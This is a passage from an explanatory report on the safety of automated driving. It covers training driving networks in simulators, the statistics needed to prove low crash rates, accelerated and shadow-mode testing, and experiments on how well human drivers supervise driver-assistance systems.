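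The kind of reinforcement learning used may be part of the problem. According to Gao and colleagues, training in both cases rewarded single plans made from recorded positions. The network tried different plans but never continued from the situations they led to, so it got no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. *Beyond the Benchmark* reports that this sort of training can also increase progress while reducing the safety margin.

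Training on the system's own driving has produced better results. Gao and colleagues started with a lane-keeping network that was not designed for turns at junctions. It came from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They adjusted only 5% of the network's weights, first on recordings and then with DAgger in the AlpaSim simulator.

| Simulator | Role | Turns passed before | Turns passed after |
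|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaSim | Used for training | 19% | 76% |
| Odyssey | Held out | 11% | 56% |
| HUGSIM | Held out | 3% | 47% |

Most of the improvement carried over to the two simulators that the network had never trained in, which is good evidence that it had learned something general about turning. When the researchers left out the examples from the network's own driving, the pass rate fell by 9 points in AlpaSim and by 14 and 15 points in the other two simulators. Even so, the network failed about half of the held-out turns, and further practice at recovering from deliberate deviations was not clearly better than training for longer.

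*RoG-DAgger* (2026) applied the same principle to SimLingo, which had far more near-collisions when driving than its training data contained. The extra training raised its driving score on Bench2Drive by 5.3 points. That benchmark uses familiar types of situation, so the gain is direct evidence of better driving but only indirect evidence of better generalisation.

In self-play, copies of a network control many cars in a simulator at once, and each learns from encounters with the others. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made a strong claim for the method in the title of their 2025 paper, *Robust autonomy emerges from self-play*. Fail2Drive has not yet tested that claim, because none of its seven systems learned this way. Reinforcement learning from camera images takes a very large amount of simulated driving, so researchers often give the network the exact positions of objects instead of images.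 PlanT 2.0's results are a reason for caution, although it learned by imitation, because it relied on traffic cones even with perfect knowledge of where things were.

### From the simulator to the road

A simulator is good for finding out why a system fails. Researchers can repeat the same junction with the same traffic and remove one sign, or turn a car by exactly 4 degrees, without anyone getting hurt. But they can't use the results to calculate how often a car would fail on real roads. Gerstenecker and colleagues chose their situations because they were unusual, so a 15-point drop in Fail2Drive can't be converted into failures per mile.

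They accept that success in CARLA does not prove a system robust on the road, but argue that it is a necessary first step. That seems right for the systems they tested, which had been trained on CARLA's graphics. The argument is less convincing for a commercial system trained on real images, which might fail in CARLA only because the images look artificial, as may have happened in NVIDIA's closed-loop tests.

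The shortcuts may also be stronger in CARLA than in a large commercial fleet. The simulator's standard roadworks always use the same few objects in much the same arrangement, so the rule "a warning sign means change lanes" is almost never wrong in training. Real roadworks vary more, so the rule will often fail in training data that includes thousands of them. But cars on real roads spend a lot of time stopped at red lights, so more data alone would not remove the shortcut that kept Codevilla's cars from moving off. Developers could measure how much of the problem remains by testing their own software in matched pairs of runs on a test track, with ordinary cones in one run and hay bales in the other.

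## How reliable a car must be when nobody supervises it

Controlled tests can't measure a car's crash rate on the road, which depends on how often the system makes dangerous errors in ordinary driving and on whether a person is there to correct them.

Suppose a system makes a dangerous error, meaning one that will cause a crash unless somebody steps in, every *L* miles on average. A human supervisor misses a share *m* of these errors. Then

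miles per crash with a supervisor = *L* / *m*

miles per crash without a supervisor = *L*

If the software makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles (*L*) and the supervisor fails to correct 1% of them (*m*), the car crashes once in a million miles with a supervisor and once in 10,000 miles without one. An owner who supervises the car for 12,000 miles a year would have to correct a dangerous error about every ten months and could expect a crash once in 83 years. That owner could easily conclude that the car hardly needs watching.

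The table below gives American crash rates for comparison. The crash counts and mileage come from *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) by NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. The last column also uses counts of the vehicles involved, which the National Safety Council (NSC) lists beside its own estimates.

| Police-reported crashes, 2024 | Number | Miles driven per crash | Miles driven per vehicle involved |
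|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,180,241 | 533,000 | 301,000 |
| With injuries but no deaths | 1,676,700 | 2.0 million | 1.1 million |
| Fatal | 36,297 | 91 million | 59 million |

The last column is the right comparison for a single car, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. By that measure, the supervised car in the example crashes less than a third as often as the average vehicle, and the unsupervised one crashes 30 times as often. The benchmark also depends on what counts as a crash. NSC estimates 13.1 million crashes in 2024, including unreported ones, so the average vehicle is in one every 141,000 miles.

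Without a supervisor, the car would need to make errors 100 times less often to match its supervised record. That improvement is two of Karpathy's nines, which would take roughly three to five years at the pace he remembered from Tesla.

### Why better software can bring smaller gains under supervision

As the software improves, the supervisor will probably miss more than 1% of its errors, because people watch less closely when there is rarely anything to correct. If errors become ten times rarer, at one in 100,000 miles, but the share missed, *m*, rises to 5%, the supervised car crashes once every 2 million miles, which makes it only twice as safe as before. If *m* rises to 10%, the supervised car is no safer at all. The car without a supervisor becomes ten times safer, but it still crashes three times as often as the average vehicle.

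*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) describes the same product of two rates and warns that supervisors find it harder to ensure safety as the automation matures.

The share of missed errors can also rise while the supervisor stays fully alert, because some errors are easier to catch than others. In the original example, a million miles contain 100 dangerous errors. Suppose 99 of them are slow drifts that the supervisor always corrects, and one is a sudden swerve that nobody could correct. An update that eliminates the drifts makes errors 100 times rarer but prevents no supervised crashes, and *m* jumps from 1% to 100%. An update that eliminates only the swerve prevents every supervised crash, but without a supervisor the car would still crash about every 10,100 miles, compared with every 10,000 before. The change in supervised crashes is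 therefore a poor measure of how much an update improves the car's own driving.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, note a similar effect with automatic safety systems. When developers change the learned software, they also change which failures the safety system has to catch.

### How many miles it takes to prove a low crash rate

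If a car has a chance *F* of failing in any given mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−*Fn*). A developer who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *F* has to drive so far that a car with that rate would get through without a failure only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*Fn*) to 0.05 gives

*n* = ln(20) / *F* ≈ 3 / *F*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the underlying formula to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They found that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

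The death rate rose during the pandemic but has since fallen back to about its earlier level. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a press release of November 2026, puts it at 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of that year, which raises the requirement to 294 million miles. Waymo had driven 200 million miles by August 2026. A fleet that drove that far without a death could show only that its rate was below 1.5.

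The choice of region matters even more. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates rates from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A developer would therefore need about 640 million miles without a death to match Rhode Island's drivers and about 190 million to match New Mexico's.

The test is also very hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as the human average has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. It would have to be about 13 times safer to have an 80% chance. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

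A large fleet will have some deaths, so its developer has to compare two rates and show that the difference is not due to chance. Let *H* be the human death rate and *A* the fraction by which the car's rate is lower. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, Kalra and Paddock's formula simplifies to

*n* ≈ 6.2 × (1 − *A*) / (*A*²*H*)

If the car is 20% safer, this comes to about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, there would be about 124 deaths with human drivers and about 99 with the cars. A count of 99 can easily vary by 10 through luck, so a shorter test would often fail to show which is safer. If the car is only 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles, because *A* is squared.

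| Human rate used by Kalra and Paddock | Miles with no failures, to show the car is no worse | Miles to show the car is 20% better |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A fleet with 200 million driverless miles therefore has enough data to compare crashes and injuries, but not deaths. Minor crashes may not predict deaths well, because a car could be excellent at avoiding minor collisions in slow traffic and still fail to see a pedestrian on a dark road.

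In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor asked why Kalra and Paddock had assumed only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would take 14 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure the death rate to within 20%. The objection is fair, since driverless fleets now have thousands of cars. Driving day and night, 3,600 cars, about as many as Waymo has, would cover 275 million miles in about four months. But they would still need about 14 years to cover 11 billion miles, and the software would change many times before they finished.

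### Why each software change reopens the question

These calculations assume that the same driving system covers every mile, on the same kinds of road. Zhao and colleagues point out that retraining the system thoroughly or moving it to another country can change its failure rate. If a fleet covers 50 million miles between major updates, no version will reach 275 million miles.

Developers should not discard all the miles driven before a software update, because most of a car's behaviour usually stays the same. But retraining an end-to-end network can change all its weights, so a correction for one situation may alter the car's behaviour in another. This makes it hard to decide how much the earlier miles should count.

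Zhao and colleagues developed a cautious way of combining earlier evidence with road testing. The assessor states a confidence θ, before the test, that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious engineering goal ε. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumption about the remaining probability, which is that the true rate lies just above the limit *p* that the developer wants to rule out. After *n* miles with no failures, their theorem gives

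confidence that the rate is at most *p* ≥ θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−(*p* − ε)*n*))

For example, if *p* is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a hundredth of that, an assessor who starts 90% confident needs about 69 million miles to reach 95%. One who starts at 50% needs 273 million, and one who starts at 10% needs 476 million.

The reduction can be large, but this example assumes someone who was already 90% sure that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come partly from simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Engineers have no comparable proof that a large driving network is safe.

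One of the researchers behind this approach defended it in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, arguing that nobody would develop a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. He also considered the plain mileage calculation useful because it shows when claims of great safety rest on far too little evidence.

### What supervised driving leaves unknown

Supervised cars could supply data from billions of miles much sooner than driverless ones, but each time a person intervenes, nobody can see what the software would have done next.

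Suppose a supervised fleet drives 10 million miles, with 20,000 interventions and 10 crashes. Without supervision, the cars would have crashed between 10 times, if no intervention was needed, and 20,010 times, if every intervention prevented a crash. That is a range from once every million miles to about once every 500 miles, and the record doesn't show where in that range the true rate lies.

A falling number of interventions doesn't resolve this, because drivers may just trust the car more. Zhao and colleagues accept that the trend is useful for planning a test programme, but argue against basing safety claims on it. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) nevertheless compared one disengagement per 50,000 miles in California with one human crash per 526,000 miles, and concluded that automated cars were substantially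 less safe than people. They acknowledged that critics consider the disengagement rate biased, but called it arguably the only public statistic for comparing different cars. Their comparison can't establish that conclusion, though it may have been correct, because many disengagements would not have led to a crash.

Drivers also choose where to use the system. Suppose it makes a dangerous error every 100,000 miles on motorways and every 1,000 miles in cities. If drivers use it on motorways for 95% of their supervised miles, it makes one error about every 16,800 miles overall. The same system in a driverless service that did half its miles in cities would make one about every 2,000 miles. Drivers may also switch the system off before a difficult junction, so the record contains no errors or interventions there.

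Other errors happen too fast for anyone to correct. If a supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 45 metres first. A car that veers sideways at 2 metres per second will hit a barrier 2 metres away before the supervisor reacts. The supervised crash record does include these errors, so it gives some idea of the least harm to expect without a supervisor.

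The supervised record can also make a system look worse than it would be without a supervisor. A nervous driver may cause a crash by braking suddenly, and a driverless version may have spare sensors or a safe-stop system that the supervised car lacks. Supervised miles therefore cannot be converted into unsupervised ones by a fixed factor.

### Replaying interventions and counting near misses

Developers can partly work out what would have happened without the human's intervention by simulating it. They load the recorded scene, remove the human's braking or steering, let the software keep driving, and check whether the car hits anything. Kalra and Paddock report that companies were already analysing interventions this way.

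In the example with 20,000 interventions, suppose the replays show that 400 would have ended in a crash. Adding the 10 actual crashes gives 410, or one every 24,400 miles, which is much more precise than "between 500 and a million". But if the replays miss a crash in just 1% of the other 19,600 interventions, that adds 196 crashes, and the true crash rate is almost 50% higher.

The simulation is most reliable over the first second or two, when other drivers would have had little time to react. Over longer periods, the result depends on how the simulator's builders expect people to behave. Replays also can't include errors that the driver never noticed and happened to cause no harm, unless the developer finds them another way.

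Near misses provide more data because they are much more common than crashes. One common measure is time to collision, the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. If near misses were always 1,000 times as common as crashes, a developer could estimate the crash rate with about a thousandth of the mileage.

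For driving software, the ratio of near misses to crashes may be unknown or change with each update. A human who often brakes late will probably crash eventually, but a network that can't recognise an overturned lorry may keep perfect distances for a million miles and then drive into one at full speed. Near misses help to find and compare familiar problems, but a low count can't rule out this kind of failure.

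### Accelerated testing

Another solution is to make the traffic more dangerous than normal and correct for this afterwards. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000. A simulator could make this happen on one trip in ten, then count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. More generally, let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a traffic sequence *x* on real roads and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. With *I*(*x*) equal to 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, *n* tests give the estimate

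crash rate ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

This technique is called importance sampling, and *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a short step-by-step account of it. The difficult part is choosing which dangers to add. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) found that it was enough to make a few vehicles behave dangerously at a few moments and leave the rest of the traffic normal.

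In a 2023 study, Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to choose those moments. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this kind of task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and contains no information about crashes. They therefore removed the uneventful moments, more than 99% of the training data, and connected the dangerous ones that remained.

In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in normal traffic and once in 311 tests in the dangerous traffic. After weighting, the two methods gave the same crash rate within the precision of the tests. Their results were also similar for the types of crash, the speeds at impact and the closeness of near misses. The accelerated method needed an average of 91,000 tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, compared with 190 million in normal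 traffic.

Feng and colleagues then put a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. They calculated that normal traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

Accelerated testing handles software updates better than road mileage does, because a developer can repeat a few hundred or a few thousand tests after every change. Its weakness is *P*(*x*), the model of normal traffic. If the model makes a dangerous cut-in ten times too rare, the estimated number of crashes from cut-ins will be ten times too low. If the test never generates a mattress in the road, the estimate will leave out crashes with mattresses. The 2023 study mainly covered road layouts and the movements of other vehicles. According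 to the study, the method could be extended to conditions such as weather, given enough data.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies the method to adaptive test environments, and *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites it as evidence that learning can actively expose a car's failures. Finding failures is easier than measuring how often they occur, because a developer can fix a fault found in an unrealistic scenario but needs a realistic model of traffic to estimate how many crashes the fault would cause.

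### Running the software silently and starting small

Developers can also run new software in what is often called shadow mode. A human drives while the software receives the car's sensor data and plans its own path without controlling the car. The developers then look for differences between the human's driving and the software's plan, such as a moment when the human braked hard and the software planned to continue.

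Silent running puts nobody at extra risk and can cover every trip, including trips when a driver would have switched the assistant off. It can also show whether the software detected a pedestrian known to be there. But like any open-loop test, it is limited as a test of driving because the software's plans don't affect what happens next.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that some uncertainty would remain whatever methods developers used, and that pilot studies might be essential before widespread use. A small pilot can quickly reveal a bad system. Fifty driverless cars that each cover 200 miles a day drive 10,000 miles daily, so a fleet of the cars in the first example would have about one crash a day. A fleet as safe as the average American vehicle would have a police-reported crash about once a month. But at the death rate of early 2026, the first death in such a pilot would take about 27 years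 on average.

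## Experiments on people who supervise driving systems

The share of errors that a supervisor misses was an assumption in the examples above. Researchers have studied what it depends on by watching people supervise real and simulated cars. Many start from an argument that is older than driving automation.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator's job is then mostly to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong, and people do both badly.

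After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep paying attention to a display on which almost nothing happens. Taking over from an automated system is hard because manual skills fade without use and an operator needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. Someone who has only been watching has to act without it, usually when the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than normal to control. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the most operator training.

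A supervised car divides the work in much the same way. The software drives the long, easy stretches, and the driver is responsible for a few unpredictable seconds. Most drivers get only a manual to prepare them for this, whereas plant operators and pilots receive training.

Psychologists distinguish two ways a supervisor's attention can fail. Vigilance declines when a person watches for something that rarely happens. Complacency means checking less because the system has nearly always been right. Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits* reports that NASA's cockpit researchers saw a related pattern in airline pilots, who found automation harder to monitor as it became more foolproof.

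### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

The Volvo study *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether reminders and training could keep a driver ready to act. Its 106 participants were Volvo employees who didn't work on automation. Each sat at the wheel of an XC90 that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly as it followed another car around a rural test track at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, about three seconds before the XC90 would reach it.

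| Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A short briefing | None | The car braked by itself. One driver steered before it did. |
| 16 | A two-page manual | To look at the road | 5 hit the bag |
| 30 | Classroom training | To look at the road | 7 hit the bag or the inflatable car |
| 30 | Classroom training | To look at the road and hold the wheel | 9 hit the bag or the inflatable car |

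Without reminders, the drivers' attention soon lapsed. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and the longest glance away lasted nearly 40 seconds. One driver was asleep when the car reached the obstacle, and then pressed the accelerator when asked to brake.

In the other groups, the car didn't brake for the obstacle, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit it, even though drivers had been told in classroom training that the car would not detect objects on the road and had watched a video of such a case. A reminder to hold the wheel didn't help either. Slightly more drivers crashed with it than without it, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

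Looking at the road was not enough because a driver who sees an obstacle still has to realise that the car won't deal with it. Of the 16 drivers who crashed after the classroom training, 11 said they had understood too late that they needed to act. Some had expected the car to brake because it had braked smoothly behind the other car all along. The driver of an ordinary car never has to predict this, because nothing else will brake. A supervisor who waits one second to see whether the software will react uses up a third of the time available.

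Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. However, they gave these ratings after the event, so those who crashed may have overstated their trust to explain the crash.

One failure did not make drivers much more careful. In the group with the two-page manual, the car drifted slowly into the neighbouring lane 15 minutes before it reached the bag. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and the car eventually steered itself back. Five then hit the bag.

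Victor and colleagues emphasise expectation over attention, but among drivers who had the classroom training, 38% of those who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. The drivers also had reasons to wait, since they knew they were in a study, a safety driver was in the car, and the obstacles were soft. Two of the drivers who hit the bag said they had decided not to intervene. No group drove the route manually, so the experiment can't show how many alert drivers would have hit the same obstacle in an ordinary car. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of errors that supervisors miss in everyday driving, but it is good evidence that neither eyes on the road nor hands on the wheel guarantees a response.

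### A month with an assistant

Researchers can't stage dangerous failures on public roads, so they lend people cars fitted with cameras and record how the drivers' behaviour changes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has done several such studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers. Some drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The others drove a Volvo S90, whose Pilot Assist feature also steers. At first, drivers used their phones or took their hands off the wheel about as often with assistance as without it. After a month with Pilot Assist, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as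 likely to do so as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to 29 Volvo drivers in three groups. The earliest group was the Volvo sample from 2021, and Volvo updated the cars' software between groups. The table shows the share of motorway driving time that drivers spent eating, grooming, handling a phone or doing something similar.

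| Software | Mode | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (10 drivers) | Manual | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| | Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| After one update (10 drivers) | Manual | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| | Pilot Assist | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| After two updates (9 drivers) | Manual | 15.2% | 18.7% |
| | Pilot Assist | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled in the two earlier groups, while drivers in the last group were distracted about a third of the time from the start. Drivers in the original group also had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their time with Pilot Assist in the first half of the month and 6.2% in the second.

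The increases are based on very little driving. In the second half of the month, the original group used Pilot Assist for about an hour in total and the next group for about 36 minutes, so one long meal could noticeably change the result. The last group used it for nearly eight hours. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) states that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but for the first two groups this was true only in the second half of the month. Drivers also chose when to switch the assistant on, and if they chose easy stretches of road, they might have eaten more there even without it.

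In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues studied how people adapt to attention reminders. They lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used an assistant that steers and controls speed. In a month, these drivers drove 12,161 miles using Tesla's Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles.

The drivers learned when the reminders came and how to give the car the signal it required before going back to what they were doing. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of reminders that escalated to louder warnings fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. Around each initial reminder, drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things than in the first week, and they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after the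 reminder stopped.

This resembles an old problem in control rooms. Managers made operators keep a written log to get them to watch their instruments, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

It is unclear whether the change made the Tesla drivers more or less safe. Long lapses, which carry a higher crash risk than short ones, became rarer, but short lapses became more common. Mueller and colleagues examined only the moments around reminders, so their figures don't measure how attentive drivers were over whole trips.

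### Evidence that drivers stay alert

The main opposing evidence is *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), in which Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT reported that Autopilot users kept what the researchers called functional vigilance. The drivers in their dataset used Autopilot for 34.8% of their miles. The researchers reviewed 18,928 occasions on which Autopilot was switched off and looked for "tricky situations", in which the driver had to deal with a difficulty.

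They found 8,729 of these according to the abstract, or 8,682 according to Rei's summary, *MIT Study*, on the technology site Slashdot. Rei reports that drivers anticipated the problem and acted before it developed in 90.6% of cases, and responded promptly after it appeared in another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% were classed as "other". The researchers recorded no slow or missed responses. The dataset covered 323,384 miles, far more than the test-track or month-long studies, and the drivers were going about their normal lives with no experimenter in the car. On this evidence, most people do not quickly stop supervising when they use driver assistance.

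But the researchers looked for missed problems only where Autopilot had been switched off. If a driver missed an error and the car came through safely, Autopilot would usually have stayed on, and the sample would not include the event. The finding of zero missed problems is therefore partly a result of how they chose the events. Where a driver acted early, nobody can tell whether the software would have failed. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* also argues that the work falls well short of settling the safety concerns and avoids the harder questions about how people interact with automation.

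The mileage is also small for studying crashes. Drivers covered about 112,500 miles with Autopilot, roughly a third of the distance an average American vehicle travels between police-reported crashes.

Tricky situations came at least once every 13 Autopilot miles on average. A commuter would meet several a week and would learn where the system struggled. Volvo's test drivers, by contrast, had just had half an hour of almost faultless driving. Frequent, visible mistakes may have kept the Tesla drivers alert. If so, their record is weak evidence of how well people would supervise a system that errs once in thousands of miles. Fridman and colleagues' data fit this explanation but can't be used to test it, because they include no comparison with a more reliable system.

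### How long it takes to regain control

Take-over time is usually the time between a warning, or the start of a hazard, and the driver's first steering or braking. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies, mostly in simulators, in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). The average times ranged from under one second to nearly 20 seconds, with a mean of about 2.7 seconds.

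Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a phone or tablet, or doing something that required looking away from the road. They were faster in urgent situations, when the warning included sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal, and when they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment. Because practice helps, averages from repeated trials can overstate how prepared people would be for their first real failure. Many drivers are also slower than average, so a designer who allowed only the average of 2.7 seconds would leave them too little time.

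Drivers in Mueller and colleagues' study took 2.6 seconds on average to put a hand on the wheel after a reminder began, and they only had to respond to a familiar icon. To regain control in an emergency, a driver also has to look up, find the hazard, judge the speeds and positions of nearby vehicles, choose between braking and steering, and steer by the right amount. People who drive manually already have most of the information needed for this, because they have been using it continuously. The plant operators Bainbridge described needed a quarter of an hour or more to build up the equivalent.

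In Victor and colleagues' experiment, nine drivers crashed after being told to hold the wheel. Seven of them had their hands on it in the 15 seconds before impact, so they didn't need to reach for it, but they still didn't steer in time.

Most laboratory take-overs begin with a warning, which suits conditional automation (Level 3), where the system must issue a take-over request. A Level 2 system can't warn about an obstacle it has failed to detect, so the supervisor has to notice the error as well as correct it. Take-over times measured from a warning are therefore likely to underestimate how long a supervisor needs when using driver assistance.

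### What driver monitoring measures

Carmakers can't observe whether a driver is thinking about the road, so they monitor behaviour that usually accompanies attention. The simplest method uses a torque sensor, which measures turning force on the steering wheel. Autopilot relied on one in the cars that Mueller and colleagues studied. A capacitive sensor detects a hand touching the wheel, and a camera can track the driver's head or eyes.

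When the signal is missing for too long, the system escalates its warnings. The Tesla first displayed a small grey icon of hands on a wheel and a flashing blue light, typically for up to 15 seconds. If the driver didn't respond, the icon turned red and a tone sounded. Finally, the tone became continuous, the car slowed down, and Autopilot was unavailable for the rest of the trip. Designers make the first warnings gentle to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving.

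The torque sensor was a poor measure of whether people were holding the wheel. About half of the initial reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on it but weren't turning it hard enough. Drivers could also satisfy the system with a knee or by rolling a dial on the wheel. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, an interview study of people who used Autopilot and the early city-street version of Full Self-Driving, quotes one driver who found it hard to prove their hands were on the wheel without switching Autopilot off by accident.

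Cameras measure something closer to attention, and reminders based on gaze change where people look. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, drivers had their eyes on the road 76% of the time without reminders and 93% of the time with them, measured between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle. Glances away of more than eight seconds disappeared in the group with the two-page manual, but that group also had better instructions, so the reminders may not be the only cause.

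Escalation also affects behaviour. The drivers studied by Mueller and colleagues had nine lockouts in the first week and one in the fourth. One person accounted for 12 of the study's 16 lockouts, so this is weak evidence about drivers in general, but it suggests that losing the feature can influence the people who misuse it most.

In the Volvo experiments, a researcher in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and triggered the reminders, so poor eye-tracking software can't explain the crashes. The monitoring worked and most drivers looked ahead, but some still believed that the car would brake, and a gaze camera can't detect that mistaken belief.

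### Hands-free and city-street systems

The road studies above used cars that required hands on the wheel, and the comparison of the three Volvo groups covered only driving on motorways and similar roads. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) reported the Volvo results in a journal eight years after the first software update, so even a recent publication can describe old technology. There is much less experimental evidence on assistants that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, or that handle junctions and pedestrians.

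The driving-simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared people driving manually with people supervising a hands-off system, by day and after dark. In three situations where a hazard developed, the supervisors made their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision, measured by time to collision. Most manual drivers acted before the danger appeared, for example by slowing before a pedestrian stepped out, whereas supervisors more often reacted afterwards. The researchers found only one difference in how soon people first looked at a hazard, and they suspected it was due to chance. These findings match the Volvo results, in which people saw the problem but acted late or not at all.

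City streets could make supervision easier in some ways, because more happens there to keep drivers looking around. One user in the interview study found it easy to take over from Full Self-Driving, because their hands were already on the wheel and would switch the system off if the wheel jerked suddenly against them. But errors in a city are more varied than drifting out of a lane. A driver might have to recognise within a second that the car has wrongly predicted what a cyclist will do, while its speed and steering still look normal. A motorway study cannot show which effect is larger.

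### Whether a better system makes a worse supervisor

As a driving system makes fewer errors, the driver supervising it probably becomes less likely to catch any given error. The car may still crash less often, because there are fewer errors to catch. Researchers have measured parts of this claim and inferred the rest.

The experiments have compared driving with assistance to driving without it. Drivers in several of the Volvo comparisons were more distracted with assistance, and the simulator drivers responded later. A meta-analysis of 18 studies from aviation and process control, cited by Victor and colleagues, found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at recovering when it failed. However, that analysis compared how much of the task was automated, and a system can take over more of a task without making fewer mistakes.

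The Volvo updates came closest to a test of better software. After the first update, the car kept steering through curves and past exits where its steering had previously cut out. Drivers with the first update were somewhat more distracted while using Pilot Assist, and drivers with both updates were much more distracted. But the group with both updates also drove much more on motorways, and its training emphasised the system's benefits, whereas the earlier training had emphasised the system's limits. The second update also changed the warnings. Reagan and colleagues said they couldn't attribute the differences to the software.

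None of these driving experiments varied only how often the system failed. A direct test would randomly assign drivers to a version of the same assistant that errs either every week or once a year, and compare how the two groups handle the next error. The test would have to be very large because errors can be so rare. Mueller and colleagues' 14 drivers drove enough miles in a month to encounter about one error from a system that makes one every 10,000 miles. A thousand people driving 1,000 assisted miles each would encounter about 100. The researchers would also have to let those errors happen in real traffic.

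## Narrow driving tasks that became useful early

People are bad at supervising a system that rarely fails, and a car with no supervisor has to be extremely reliable. Some automated functions avoided most of these problems because their developers gave them a narrow task. Emergency braking supplements a human driver. Other functions work only in an easy setting, such as a motorway, or on a site or route that an operator controls.

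### The 1995 drive across America

Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, of Carnegie Mellon University, left Pittsburgh on 23 July 1995 in a modified Pontiac minivan and reached San Diego eight days later. A program called RALPH steered for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). The two researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*.

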